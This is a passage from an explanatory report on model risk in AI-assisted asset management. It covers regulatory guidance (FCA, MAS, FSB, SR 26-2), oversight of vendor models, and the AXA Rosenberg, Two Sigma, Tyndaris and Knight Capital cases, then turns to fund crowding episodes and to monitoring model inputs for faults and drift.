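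**United Kingdom.** Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The FCA can penalise a manager personally when the firm breaks a rule in his or her area, but it must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. For a recommender, reasonable steps might include reading the validation report, paying for the repairs it recommends and checking that they were made. Portfolio managers usually aren't senior managers, but the firm must assess whether they are fit for their jobs.

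The FCA has said it will regulate AI mainly through this regime and other existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that this is not light-touch supervision. A regime based on responsibility lets a firm choose how to control a model, but a manager may learn only after a loss whether the FCA thinks the steps they took were reasonable.

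**Singapore.** The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Firms should have their oversight and risk-management systems in place from 7 October 2027 and meet the expectations on controls and capabilities from 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

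The first phase includes an inventory that records each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The second includes rigorous testing, monitoring, human control and enough skilled staff. Basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as with software that proofreads emails, but they will seldom be enough for a recommendation system that influences which shares clients own.

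The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the 2025 draft guidelines as non-binding in *From principles to practice*, but expects MAS to examine firms' AI controls in routine inspections. Under the draft, people who monitor an AI system should have the ability and authority to do so, and the firm should design the system to make their work possible. A firm that gives a reviewer four minutes for each idea and no practical way to reject one would fall short of that.

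The **Financial Stability Board (FSB)** coordinates the work of national financial regulators. The consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) set out 12 practices for all types of financial institution and stated that they were not an international standard. The final version of October 2026 gives boards and senior managers the task of keeping AI use in line with the firm's strategy and risk appetite, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

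The final version also has stronger recommendations on AI agents. The FSB says firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. An asset manager might require approval for any investment in a company the fund has never owned, any order above €5 million and any change to the agent's instructions. The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

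### The banking guidance that asset managers borrowed

Most asset managers never had to follow SR 11-7. They probably borrowed it because the SEC had published nothing as detailed about models and many validators had trained at banks. Managers owned by banks often came under their parent's policy. Firms that followed SR 11-7 got a ready-made set of roles and tests, and could tell clients and regulators that they used a recognised method.

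SR 26-2 is looser than SR 11-7, the guidance it replaced. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the bank decide how often to validate. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

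SR 26-2 also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call new and rapidly changing, but it still covers neural networks that only predict or rank. At a bank, it would therefore cover the transformer that Kelly and colleagues used to rank US shares, but not the 44 agents that Ang and colleagues used to build a portfolio. The boundary is awkward for systems like Man Group's AlphaGPT, because the agent that invents a trading signal would fall outside the guidance while the signal itself would probably fall within it.

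If an asset manager's policy simply refers to the current US banking guidance, it may have stopped covering AI agents in April 2026, even though its wording stayed the same. The Federal Reserve tells banks to decide on suitable controls for tools the guidance leaves out, and asset managers can do the same. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, announced the agencies' plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including newer kinds such as agents.

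The guidance has other gaps for an asset manager. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, but a misplaced decimal point in a spreadsheet that turns ranks into position sizes can do as much damage as an error in the model. It is also written for banks, which bear many of their own losses. An asset manager's clients bear most of the losses, and the guidance doesn't cover when to tell them about an error or how to compensate them.

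### Models bought from vendors

A firm that buys a recommender has the same duties to clients as if it had built the model, even though it usually can't see the code, the weights or all of the training data. A contract may let the firm recover money from the vendor after a loss, but it doesn't transfer the firm's duty of care.

The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate vendor models too, themselves or through an outside party, and to keep comparing the models' output with actual outcomes. An asset manager can do much of this without seeing the vendor's code. It can save each list on the day it arrives, so that the vendor can't improve the record later, and compare the picks with those of a simple formula. If the vendor accepts test inputs, the firm can raise Tarn's profit by €10 million and check whether the score moves in a sensible direction.

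The same access helps the firm detect unannounced changes. The firm could submit the same 100 invented companies every week. If a model normally gives identical scores for identical inputs, a different score means something has changed. For a language model whose answers vary, the firm would have to repeat the test and compare averages.

Testing may not reveal what data the vendor used, or how many other funds receive the same list and might sell the same shares at the same time. The firm should ask for this information before signing, along with advance notice of changes and the right to keep using the old version for a while. DORA, the EU law on digital resilience, requires some of these protections. Where a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial firm rights of access, inspection and audit.

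If the vendor refuses to answer, the firm can limit how much it relies on the model. The Business Times reports that MAS tells institutions to consider limiting, suspending or replacing an outside AI service whose risks they can't bring within their own limits. These steps are realistic only if the fund can run without the service, so the firm should test a replacement, or a period without any model, in advance.

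### Industry objections and the regulators' replies

ASIFMA, an association of about 150 banks, asset managers and other firms, accepted the aims of the draft Singapore guidelines in its response but objected to much of the detail (ASIFMA, 2026). Its members would bear the cost of complying, so they have an interest in lighter rules, but several of the association's points are sound.

ASIFMA opposed a dedicated AI committee because most firms already have committees that could do the work. MAS agreed, and the final guidelines let firms use existing structures if they provide adequate oversight. ASIFMA also suggested more time or a phased start, and MAS gave firms a second year for the more demanding controls.

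ASIFMA and MAS remained further apart on vendors. ASIFMA argued that vendors should answer for what they control, and that firms can't apply full controls to every supplier that happens to use AI. MAS kept financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI from third parties. MAS's position is better for a recommender, because clients choose the asset manager and usually don't know who supplied its model. ASIFMA's objection is stronger for incidental uses, such as a payroll company that uses AI to sort its email.

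ASIFMA also objected to treating complexity as a main measure of risk, arguing that a simple model can seriously harm clients while a complicated internal tool may do little damage. The Zillow add-ons support the point about simple models, since they adjusted each offer by a plain sum of money. But complexity affects how long an error stays hidden, so a firm should consider both complexity and potential harm.

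ASIFMA warned that exact results are often impossible to reproduce, especially with models that keep changing. The kind of archive that Ang and colleagues recommend would address much of this concern, because an auditor could see what the portfolio manager saw. ASIFMA also doubted that every system can have a "kill switch" that disables it at once. A recommender is easy to turn off, since the firm can stop delivering the list. But the fund would still own the shares it had bought on the model's advice, and somebody would have to decide what to do with them.

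## Cases in which errors and model changes went unstopped

A firm can have committees, written procedures and staff who know about a fault in a model, and still let the model run. SEC orders describe how this happened at AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and Knight Capital, which all settled without admitting or denying the findings. A London lawsuit between the asset manager Tyndaris and a client concerned losses from trades by an AI system.

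Only the Tyndaris case clearly involved a system sold as AI. AXA Rosenberg used an automated investment model, and the SEC doesn't mention machine learning in its orders. Two Sigma's models forecast how securities would perform, but the SEC calls them only "computer-based algorithmic investment models", which may or may not include machine learning. Knight was a broker, not a fund manager, and the error was in its ordinary order-routing software.

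### AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, based in Orinda, California, managed about $70 billion for pension funds and other institutions at the end of 2009. One company in the group, the Barr Rosenberg Research Center, built a model that the group's asset managers used for all their investment decisions. The SEC's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011) describes the model's three parts. The Alpha Model evaluated companies by their earnings and valuation. The Risk Model measured the risks of individual shares and also "common factor" risks, which affect many shares at once, such as trouble in the oil industry or in one country. The Optimizer weighed these results against each other and recommended a portfolio for each client, after which people rarely intervened.

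In April 2007 the research center introduced a new Risk Model, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the Optimizer. Some parts of the Risk Model sent percentages and others sent decimals, but the code failed to convert the decimals. As a result, the Optimizer gave common factor risks far too little weight.

Suppose a portfolio has a yearly risk of 2% from its individual shares and 4% from its industries and countries. If the two are independent, the total is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5%. If the Optimizer receives the 4% as 0.04 and reads it as 0.04%, it calculates a total of 2.0%. It can then keep buying shares in one industry because the extra risk appears to be almost zero. AXA Rosenberg's clients were complaining that their portfolios held too much in certain industries.

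The research center ran simulations before releasing the new Risk Model, but the simulations did not reveal the mistake, and nobody independent checked the two programmers' code. A tester could have doubled one industry's risk in the data to see whether the Optimizer bought less of that industry. With the faulty code, the portfolio would hardly have changed.

In June 2009, 26 months after the release, an employee working on the next version of the Risk Model noticed odd differences between the two versions and traced them to the error. He presented the error to senior staff and proposed fixing it immediately. The SEC's first order calls the most senior person at that meeting only the "Senior Official". The SEC's September 2011 *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* names him as Barr Rosenberg, who had created the model, chaired the group and owned or controlled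 21% of it.

Rosenberg told the staff to keep quiet and leave the error in place until the next version was ready. When the employee asked whether the group's chief investment officer should know, Rosenberg said no.

A second team, in London, had been testing the model since early 2009 because of the clients' complaints. It reported to the chief investment officer and discussed its findings with the employee who already knew about the error. By August the team had nearly found the error on its own, and in early September some of the research center's staff admitted that it existed.

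On 24 September the investment committee approved a change that fixed the error for portfolios managed in the United States. Some members did not know about the error or that the change was meant to correct it. In early October a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The firm corrected the remaining portfolios by early November. The group's chief executive learned of the error only in late November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him.

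The firm did not tell clients about the error until 15 April 2010, almost ten months after its discovery. It spent part of that time on an internal investigation and informed the SEC on 31 March, the day examiners arrived at its offices. In July 2009, when a client asked about weak returns, the firm blamed market volatility. In August, it assured another client that the common factor controls were working.

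The firm's escalation policy required staff to tell top management about any control failure that had cost $25,000 or could cost $100,000. The final estimate of the loss was more than $215 million. Clients had been told that the investment committee reviewed changes to the model, but the committee rarely met, and the internal audit programme did not cover the research center. Only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted employees, none with compliance duties, could see all of the code.

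**Loss and penalties.** The error harmed 608 of the group's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. Cornerstone Research, an outside firm, calculated the loss by estimating each portfolio's excess exposure each month and what it cost. The group repaid the full amount and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million, and the SEC barred him from the industry. Pension funds that had sued the group reported a further $65 million settlement (Stempel, 2011, *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million*). Assets had fallen to $29 billion by June 2011, partly because clients left over the error.

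The meeting in June 2009 was the clearest chance for a person to stop the error. The employee had found the cause and knew how to fix it, but the man who rejected the fix had built the model, chaired the group and stood to lose from bad publicity. The settlement required an anonymous reporting line that bypassed the research center and went to a compliance committee, and it made the center's director report to the group's chief executive.

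Better testing in 2007 might have saved clients more money than disclosing the error as soon as it was discovered in 2009, since 26 of the roughly 29 months in which it affected US-managed portfolios came before the discovery. However, the SEC's orders don't divide the loss between the two periods, and losses probably varied from month to month because the 29 months included the financial crisis.

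The SEC (2012) later credited a former senior executive of the firm with substantial cooperation in its investigation, which suggests that regulators depend on insiders to reconstruct such events.

### Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York hedge fund manager whose computer models forecast how securities will perform. An employee allegedly altered the models on purpose, using a weakness the firm already knew about, whereas the fault in the AXA Rosenberg case was an accident.

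Two Sigma stored some of its models' parameters in a database that many employees could edit, so a researcher could change a live model without approval. The SEC's order of January 2025 found that employees had recognised this weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. The SEC also found that the firm had failed to supervise the employee who made such changes. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties.

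In September 2025 the SEC sued that employee, Jian Wu, and prosecutors charged him with crimes. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He had told Two Sigma that the models produced unique forecasts, but his changes made them effectively copy the forecasts of the firm's other models. No court has ruled on these allegations.

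The copying matters because a firm that combines many models relies on their errors being different. Suppose a fund averages the forecasts of ten models equally, and four of them copy a fifth without the fund's knowledge. Half of the average now comes from one forecast, so the fund takes much larger positions on it than anybody intended. A portfolio manager who saw those five models recommend the same share would also mistake their agreement for independent support for buying it.

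The SEC alleges that model changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies, and that this cost certain clients at least $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the clients.

The Justice Department alleges that Wu got past Two Sigma's review by changing his models' parameters after the firm had approved them, and by testing the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. Two Sigma paid him about $23 million in inflated year-end compensation. When the firm discovered the changes, he allegedly made more of them to hide what he had done. It dismissed him in 2024. He faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, with a maximum of 20 years in prison for each, and was a fugitive in September 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

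The best time to prevent the alleged changes was in 2019, more than two and a half years before the first one. Removing the researchers' right to edit live parameters would have required building an approval step and would probably have slowed legitimate work. Those drawbacks were immediate, while the harm was still hypothetical, which may explain the delay.

Two fairly easy checks could have revealed the changes even while the database was open. Every night, software could have compared each live parameter with the approved version and reported any difference to someone outside the research team. The firm could also have tracked the correlation between each pair of models' forecasts. If it rose from 0.2 at approval to 0.95 a month later, somebody should have asked why. Neither check would have revealed misleading test data before approval. Validators have to choose the test data themselves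 to guard against that.

Two Sigma rewarded researchers for useful new models, but copying a successful model is much easier than inventing one. A firm that pays researchers for original models therefore has to keep measuring how original each model is after its release.

### Tyndaris and the K1 system

Tyndaris and its client MMWWVWM Limited, the investment company of Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Kin-kan, had a dispute over a system that placed its own trades. According to a May 2019 Bloomberg report, the fullest public account, Tyndaris offered Li a strategy run by a system named K1. K1 was supposed to read news and social media, predict the movements of US share-index futures (contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500), and send orders to a broker. Its developers had designed it to adjust its strategy as it learned, so it used machine learning if it worked as described.

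After seeing simulations with high returns, Li let K1 manage $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was his own and the rest borrowed. K1 started trading in late 2017 and was regularly losing money by February 2018. On 14 February it lost more than $20 million, about 0.8% of the total but about 8% of the $250 million Li had put in.

Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. Li's company counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. The loss on 14 February came from a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Li's lawyers argued that a system as sophisticated as the one he had been promised would not have triggered the order. Tyndaris denied misleading him and said it had never guaranteed a profit.

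The High Court dealt with procedural matters, but the parties reportedly settled before trial. No judge decided whether K1 was faulty, whether Tyndaris had misdescribed it, or who should pay when an AI system loses a client's money. The settlement terms are not public, and no regulator imposed a penalty for the alleged conduct.

K1 may have worked as designed and still made poor predictions, so the case does not prove that an AI system failed. Clients accept the risk of poor predictions unless the manager has misrepresented it. If K1 did work as designed, the case would be about how Tyndaris sold the system.

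K1 traded without waiting for approval, so a person had two main ways to limit the loss. Tyndaris could have paused the system when its results differed from the simulations, although a few months of losses are weak evidence that a strategy has stopped working. Li could have started with less borrowed money. If the total invested had been $500 million instead of $2.5 billion, the same percentage loss on 14 February would have cost him about $4 million. He could also have asked Tyndaris for a period of paper trading first.

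### Knight Capital

Knight Capital traded US shares for customers and for itself, and accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. Its system did not choose investments, but the firm's collapse on 1 August 2012 shows how much damage software can do after someone else has decided to trade.

The system, called SMARS, received large "parent" orders and divided them into smaller "child" orders for exchanges and other trading venues. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If activated after that, Power Peg would keep sending child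 orders even when the parent order was complete.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight planned to remove at the same time. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

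**Warnings before the market opened.** From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, almost an hour and a half before trading began at 9:30, Knight's software sent a group of employees 97 emails with the message "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which sent millions of child orders in 45 minutes. Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 companies and was left with about $3.5 billion in long positions and about $3.15 billion in short positions. Getting out of them cost more than $460 million.

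Knight's controls could not stop the 212 orders that led to its unwanted positions. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up, but had not connected the limit to any automatic control. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff noticed them growing at the opening, but could not quickly tell where they came from because the account combined trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, and lagged when volume was high. Knight also capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not cover these orders because they had arrived before the opening.

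The technicians had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system and tried to repair it while it was trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Going back to the previous version is often a sensible response to a bad release, but here the previous version contained the fault, so those servers activated Power Peg too and the losses grew faster.

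Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a yearly certificate that he believed certified the controls themselves, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

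Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

A second technician could have prevented the loss by checking eight servers. Someone who read the emails could still have stopped SMARS before the opening. After 9:30, the best protection would have been a program that compared the number of shares ordered with the number traded and stopped the system when they differed. As in Citigroup's 2022 trading error, people had information about the problem, but no hard limit stopped the orders in time.

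An asset manager can use the same protection for a recommender's proposals. If the portfolio manager has approved 150,000 shares of Tarn Pumps, the trading software should refuse any order that would exceed that total, whatever the algorithm has calculated. The check should run separately from the algorithm, because Knight's order-handling system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass that information to SMARS.

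### Why no public case yet involves an AI recommendation

No regulator or court appears to have issued an order or judgment in 2025 or 2026 that blames an institutional investor's loss on investments that an AI system proposed. The charges against Wu date from 2025 but concern changes that a person allegedly made between 2021 and 2023. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such losses are rare, because a firm can lose money this way without anyone outside it finding out.

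A bad recommendation usually looks like an ordinary bad investment, even to the portfolio manager. AXA Rosenberg's clients complained about industry exposure and weak returns for months without knowing the cause.

Regulators act when a firm has misled clients, ignored known weaknesses or failed to follow its own procedures. Losing money is not in itself a breach of the law, so a firm that tested its model carefully and described it honestly would not normally face enforcement action over its losses.

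Many institutional investors also have reasons to avoid publicity. A pension fund that sues its manager draws attention to its own choice of manager. A hedge fund that admits an error may lose clients, as AXA Rosenberg did. Both sides may therefore prefer a private payment with a confidentiality clause. Zillow's losses on houses became public partly because it had to report them to shareholders, but a private fund reports mainly to its own investors.

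Former employees could disclose errors, but some firms discourage them from doing so. In its January 2025 order, the SEC also found that Two Sigma had broken the commission's whistleblower rules by requiring departing employees to declare that they had not filed a complaint with a government agency.

Public cases also take years to appear. The SEC's first order against AXA Rosenberg came almost four years after the coding error, and its order against Two Sigma came more than three years after the first alleged change. Even the Knight order, which concerned a 45-minute event visible to the whole market, took over 14 months. If an AI agent introduced a similar error into a fund in early 2026, the first official account might not appear until 2029 or 2030.

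### Comparing the cases

The table measures time to discovery from when the fault began to affect investments or orders. For Two Sigma, it uses the dates in the SEC's allegations.

| Case | Fault | Failed control | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | Code did not convert decimals to percentages | No independent check of the code; staff did not escalate the error | 26 months, then almost 10 more before clients knew |
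| Two Sigma | Employee allegedly altered approved models | Researchers could edit live parameters; the firm had known this since at least 2019 | About 21 months |
| Tyndaris | Client alleged that the manager had exaggerated the system's abilities | None established, because the case ended without a trial | Losses visible within a few months; fault never established |
| Knight Capital | Old code remained on one of eight servers | No second check of the installation; limits not connected to orders | Unusual positions visible at once; 45 minutes to stop the orders |

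Knight's loss was the fastest and the easiest to notice. Its staff could see within minutes that something was badly wrong, while AXA Rosenberg's portfolios went on looking reasonable for two years. A bad recommendation is more like the AXA Rosenberg error, because it changes which shares a fund owns without producing an obviously impossible order. Real-time alerts would probably not catch it, but independent tests of the code and comparisons between model versions might.

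These cases are known only through a regulator's investigation or a lawsuit, so we can't infer from them how often models fail. They exclude errors that a reviewer caught before any money was lost, so we also can't infer how often human oversight works. We can't tell whether machine learning is riskier than fixed formulas either, because nobody has counted the firms that use each without such an incident.

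Large losses are probably overrepresented too. Suppose half of all model errors that cost more than $100 million become public, but only one in 100 of those that cost less than $1 million do. Five cases of each kind in newspapers and court records would then imply ten large errors and 500 small ones. To measure how often errors occur, a regulator would have to make firms report how many models they use and every model error above a fixed size, including errors that raised returns.

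## When to stop following a model that is losing money

Weak returns were the first sign of AXA Rosenberg's coding error that its clients noticed, but most losing periods have other causes. When a model has lost money for six months, the cause may be bad luck, a change in the market, faulty data or other funds selling the same shares. The portfolio manager should usually keep following the model if the cause is bad luck, but if the data is faulty, every purchase based on it adds to the damage. The loss looks much the same in each case, so she needs other evidence, some of which takes years to arrive.

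### How often a good strategy loses

If returns are normally distributed, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 does worse than government bills in 16% of years. Over ten years, it has an 82% chance of at least one such year. A strategy with a ratio of 0.5 does worse than bills in nearly one year in three.

From the standard error of 1/√T given earlier, the number of years needed to tell a ratio of S from zero at two standard errors is

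T = (2/S)²

A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of returns before that ratio is two standard errors above zero, and a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs about sixteen. Even then, the measured ratio will fall short of two standard errors about half the time.

A manager can't wait that long, but she can adjust her confidence as results arrive. Suppose she gave the model an 80% chance of having a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a 20% chance of being worthless. The model has 10% volatility and trails government bills by 10% in its first year. A worthless model is 4.5 times as likely as a working one to produce that result, so the chance that hers works falls to 47%. If she had started at 50%, perhaps because the firm picked the model from hundreds of backtests, that chance would have fallen to 18%.

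Drawdowns are also common in good strategies. In the long run, the share of days on which a strategy is more than L below its peak is roughly

e^(−x), where x = 2SL/σ

and σ is its yearly volatility. With 10% volatility, a strategy with a ratio of 1 spends 14% of its days more than 10% below its peak, and one with a ratio of 0.5 spends 37%. Real returns have more extreme losses than a normal distribution, so these figures are optimistic.

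### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Typical evidence | When it arrives | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty input | Missing or impossible values; ranks jump without news | Often the same day | Stop buying and repair the data |
| Crowding | Similar funds lose on the same days, without company news | Days | Check borrowing and how fast the fund could sell |
| Changed market | Scores stop correlating with returns across the whole list | Months or years | Invest less through the model and test a new version |
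| Bad luck | None of the above | Years, if ever | Continue within limits set in advance |

A manager can detect a changed market sooner from the whole ranked list than from the fund's own return, because the list includes the shares the fund didn't buy. If a list has 1,200 shares that move independently, one month's information coefficient has a standard error of about 0.03, and two months are enough to tell a true value of 0.05 from zero. But shares move together, and if the list holds only as much information as 100 independent shares, it takes 16 months to tell the difference.

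The manager can also compare the model's results with those of a simple formula, such as buying cheap shares whose prices are rising. If both lost money, that style of investing is probably doing badly everywhere. If only the model lost money, she should look for a fault in the model or its data.

### August 2007

The best-documented case of crowding happened in the week of 6 August 2007. Hedge funds that used models to buy some US shares and sell others short lost heavily on the Tuesday and Wednesday, although the S&P 500 rose on both days. Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' positions, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold short the best-performing ones.

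The strategy had become much less profitable as more money went into similar trades. Its average daily return before costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. To earn as much in 2007 as in 1998, a fund would have needed about $9 of long and short positions for each $1 of its own capital, up from $2. Borrowing could therefore hide the decline from clients while making the fund more fragile.

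With $8 of positions for each $1 of capital, the simulated strategy lost 4.6% on Tuesday, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday, then gained 23.7% on Friday. Khandani and Lo think a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to sell quickly, possibly because its lenders demanded money after losses on credit investments. Its trades lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. Those funds then cut their own positions, which spread the losses further.

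The rebound supports this explanation, since prices would not have recovered so fast if the models had stopped working for good. Khandani and Lo call their account tentative because it relies on indirect evidence. They also imagine many funds buying every share with an odd identification number and shorting every share with an even one. If one large fund sells quickly, all of them lose, however good or bad the rule is.

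The simulated returns also show the effect that cutting positions would have had. The table starts with $100 at Monday's close and leaves out the cost of selling.

| Decision | Value at Friday's close |
|---|---|
| Sell everything at Tuesday's close | $95.4 |
| Hold throughout | $92.6 |
| Sell half at Wednesday's close | $89.2 |
| Sell everything at Wednesday's close | $84.6 |
| Sell everything at Thursday's close | $74.9 |

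Selling on Tuesday was the best choice, but few managers would have had reason to do it. Given the strategy's volatility in 2006, normally distributed returns would produce a loss as large as Tuesday's a couple of times a year. By Thursday the danger was obvious, but selling then was the worst choice.

The "hold" row assumes that the fund kept its leverage constant by shrinking its positions after each loss. Khandani and Lo instead add up the daily returns, which gives a loss of only 1.7% for the whole week. Their method assumes that the fund kept its positions at their original size, which would have required its lenders to tolerate rising leverage. They also say that actual investors who cut risk during August suffered most, while many long-term investors made money that month.

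Holding positions did not end the disruption, however. In a second study with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) found evidence that it began in July and continued until the end of 2007. They also attributed the losses partly to traders who normally buy when others sell but withdrew from the market starting on 8 August.

### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Systematic funds had a smaller episode of this kind in October 2025. They lost money every day at the start of the month and were down about 1.8% after four trading days, according to Finance News Network's *Systematic Hedge Funds Face October Losses*, which cites a Goldman Sachs client note. They lost on both the shares they owned and the shares they had sold short, while the main US indices reached record highs. The article attributes the losses to crowded trades and to funds rushing to sell at the same time. The funds were still up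 about 11% for the year.

Systematic funds' average gain for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June 2026 to 10.8% in early July, according to a Goldman note reported by CNA (2026). The funds lost about 3% of their value in little over two weeks, which Goldman attributed to bets against crowded parts of the US and Asian stock markets. Managers who pick shares by their own judgement lost 2.2% over the same period, so the losses were not confined to funds that follow models.

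The hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed later that month. Morrow and Towfighi, in *The market's big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players*, attribute this to borrowing and concentration, not to a trading model. The fund had borrowed heavily to buy AI-related shares. When they fell, its lenders made margin calls (demands for more cash or collateral), and it had to sell most of its listed holdings to a larger rival, Citadel. An index of chip shares fell more than 20% in July, so a fund that owned those shares and had borrowed $2 for each $1 of its own would have lost over 60% of its capital.

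In October 2026, investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and technology shares fell sharply. Systematic funds that buy some shares and short others lost about 1% on 15 October, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds hit by AI sell-off as Asia-focused managers lead losses*. They lost 1.3% on 22 October, their third-worst day since December 2023, according to The Business Times' *Hedge funds log widest daily drawdown since Covid in stock rout*. Stock pickers and multi-strategy funds, which divide their money among many teams, also each lost more than 1% that day. Zhen and Sen report in *Hedge fund returns worsen this week as tech selloff deepens* that losses in crowded AI-related trades forced funds to cut their positions.

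Funds designed to be independent of the market also lost money. An index of them fell 2.48%, its worst October on record, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. At the hedge fund company Marshall Wace, the model-based strategy Tops lost 3.6% that month, while Eureka, run by a team of portfolio managers, lost 5.4% (newmoney's *Hedge funds* (2026)).

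A monthly loss of 3.6% is weak evidence against a model. A strategy with 10% annual volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 1 loses at least that much in about one month in 16. The reports also group together all funds that trade by rules, so they can't show whether those using deep learning did better or worse.

### Whether shared data and models increase crowding

In the earlier example, selling €6 million of Tarn Pumps over four days would cost the fund about 0.45%. If 19 other funds with the same position sell at the same pace, the 20 funds together sell as many shares each day as normally trade in a day, and the cost rises to 2% by Wang's formula. The fund's limit on position size was based on the assumption that it would sell alone.

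Shared data can lead funds to similar positions even if each builds its own model. Khandani and Lo argue that funds studying the same price history find the same patterns, and that many also use risk software from the same few vendors. In November 2026 the research firm PivotalPath reported high and rising overlap among the ten largest multi-strategy funds, according to CNA's *Tech selloff wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting risk cuts and layoffs* (2026).

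The case against language models is more speculative. Gong argues that their effect on market stability depends on how varied they are and how much infrastructure they share, but Gong's empirical test doesn't check this part of the theory. In Gençay's experiment, the language models mostly produced variations on a handful of ideas, which hints that firms asking the same model may receive similar proposals.

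Other evidence suggests that funds using AI models may invest differently from one another. Choi and colleagues found that two OpenAI models proposed quite different portfolios, and that each model's answers varied between queries, although a firm that averages many answers to get a stable one removes much of this variation. Funds also differ in their mandates, private data and holding periods.

Recent overlap between funds' investments also has simpler explanations. Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* points out that the ten largest multi-strategy funds control about $2.2 trillion of gross assets, so they struggle to find enough separate investments. It adds that even a bet on copper may not offset one on data centres, because so much of the economy now depends on AI. Human stock pickers also crowded into AI shares, and the 2007 losses came long before today's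 language models.

Shared data therefore probably increases crowding. It is plausible but unproven that shared language models increase it further. A regulator could test this by comparing how holdings change at funds that adopt the same model with how they change at funds that don't.

### Monitoring inputs and forecasts

Software should check the model's inputs before each ranking. It can look for missing figures, prices that haven't changed for days, and impossible values such as negative trading volumes. A model that fills gaps with the middle rank, as Kelly and colleagues' does, could produce a normal-looking list even if a vendor failed to deliver the debt figures for 300 companies. The check therefore has to count missing values and block the list if there are too many.

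Drift tests look for slower changes between the training data and current data. One common measure is the population stability index. It sorts an input's values into ranges and compares the share of companies in each range now (p) with the share in the training data (q):

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Suppose each of ten valuation ranges held 10% of companies during training. If the highest range now holds 20% and the others share the rest equally, the index is 0.08. If it holds 30%, the index is 0.27, above the 0.25 that credit-scoring teams often treat as a large shift. The test works only on raw values. If the model converts each input to a rank every month, the ranks are always evenly spread and the index stays near zero even when valuations change.

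A drift alarm doesn't prove that the forecasts have become worse. All shares may have become more expensive while the cheaper ones still do better. Forecasts can also become worse without setting off an alarm, when valuations look the same as before but no longer predict returns. The firm therefore also needs to track the information coefficient, which takes longer to show a change but measures how closely forecasts match actual returns.

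Too many alarms would overwhelm the staff, as they did at Citigroup. A firm that checks 132 normally distributed inputs on 250 days a year and flags any value more than three standard deviations from its mean should expect about 89 false alarms a year. Missing data and impossible values should block the list automatically, while moderate drift can go into a weekly report.

### Loss limits

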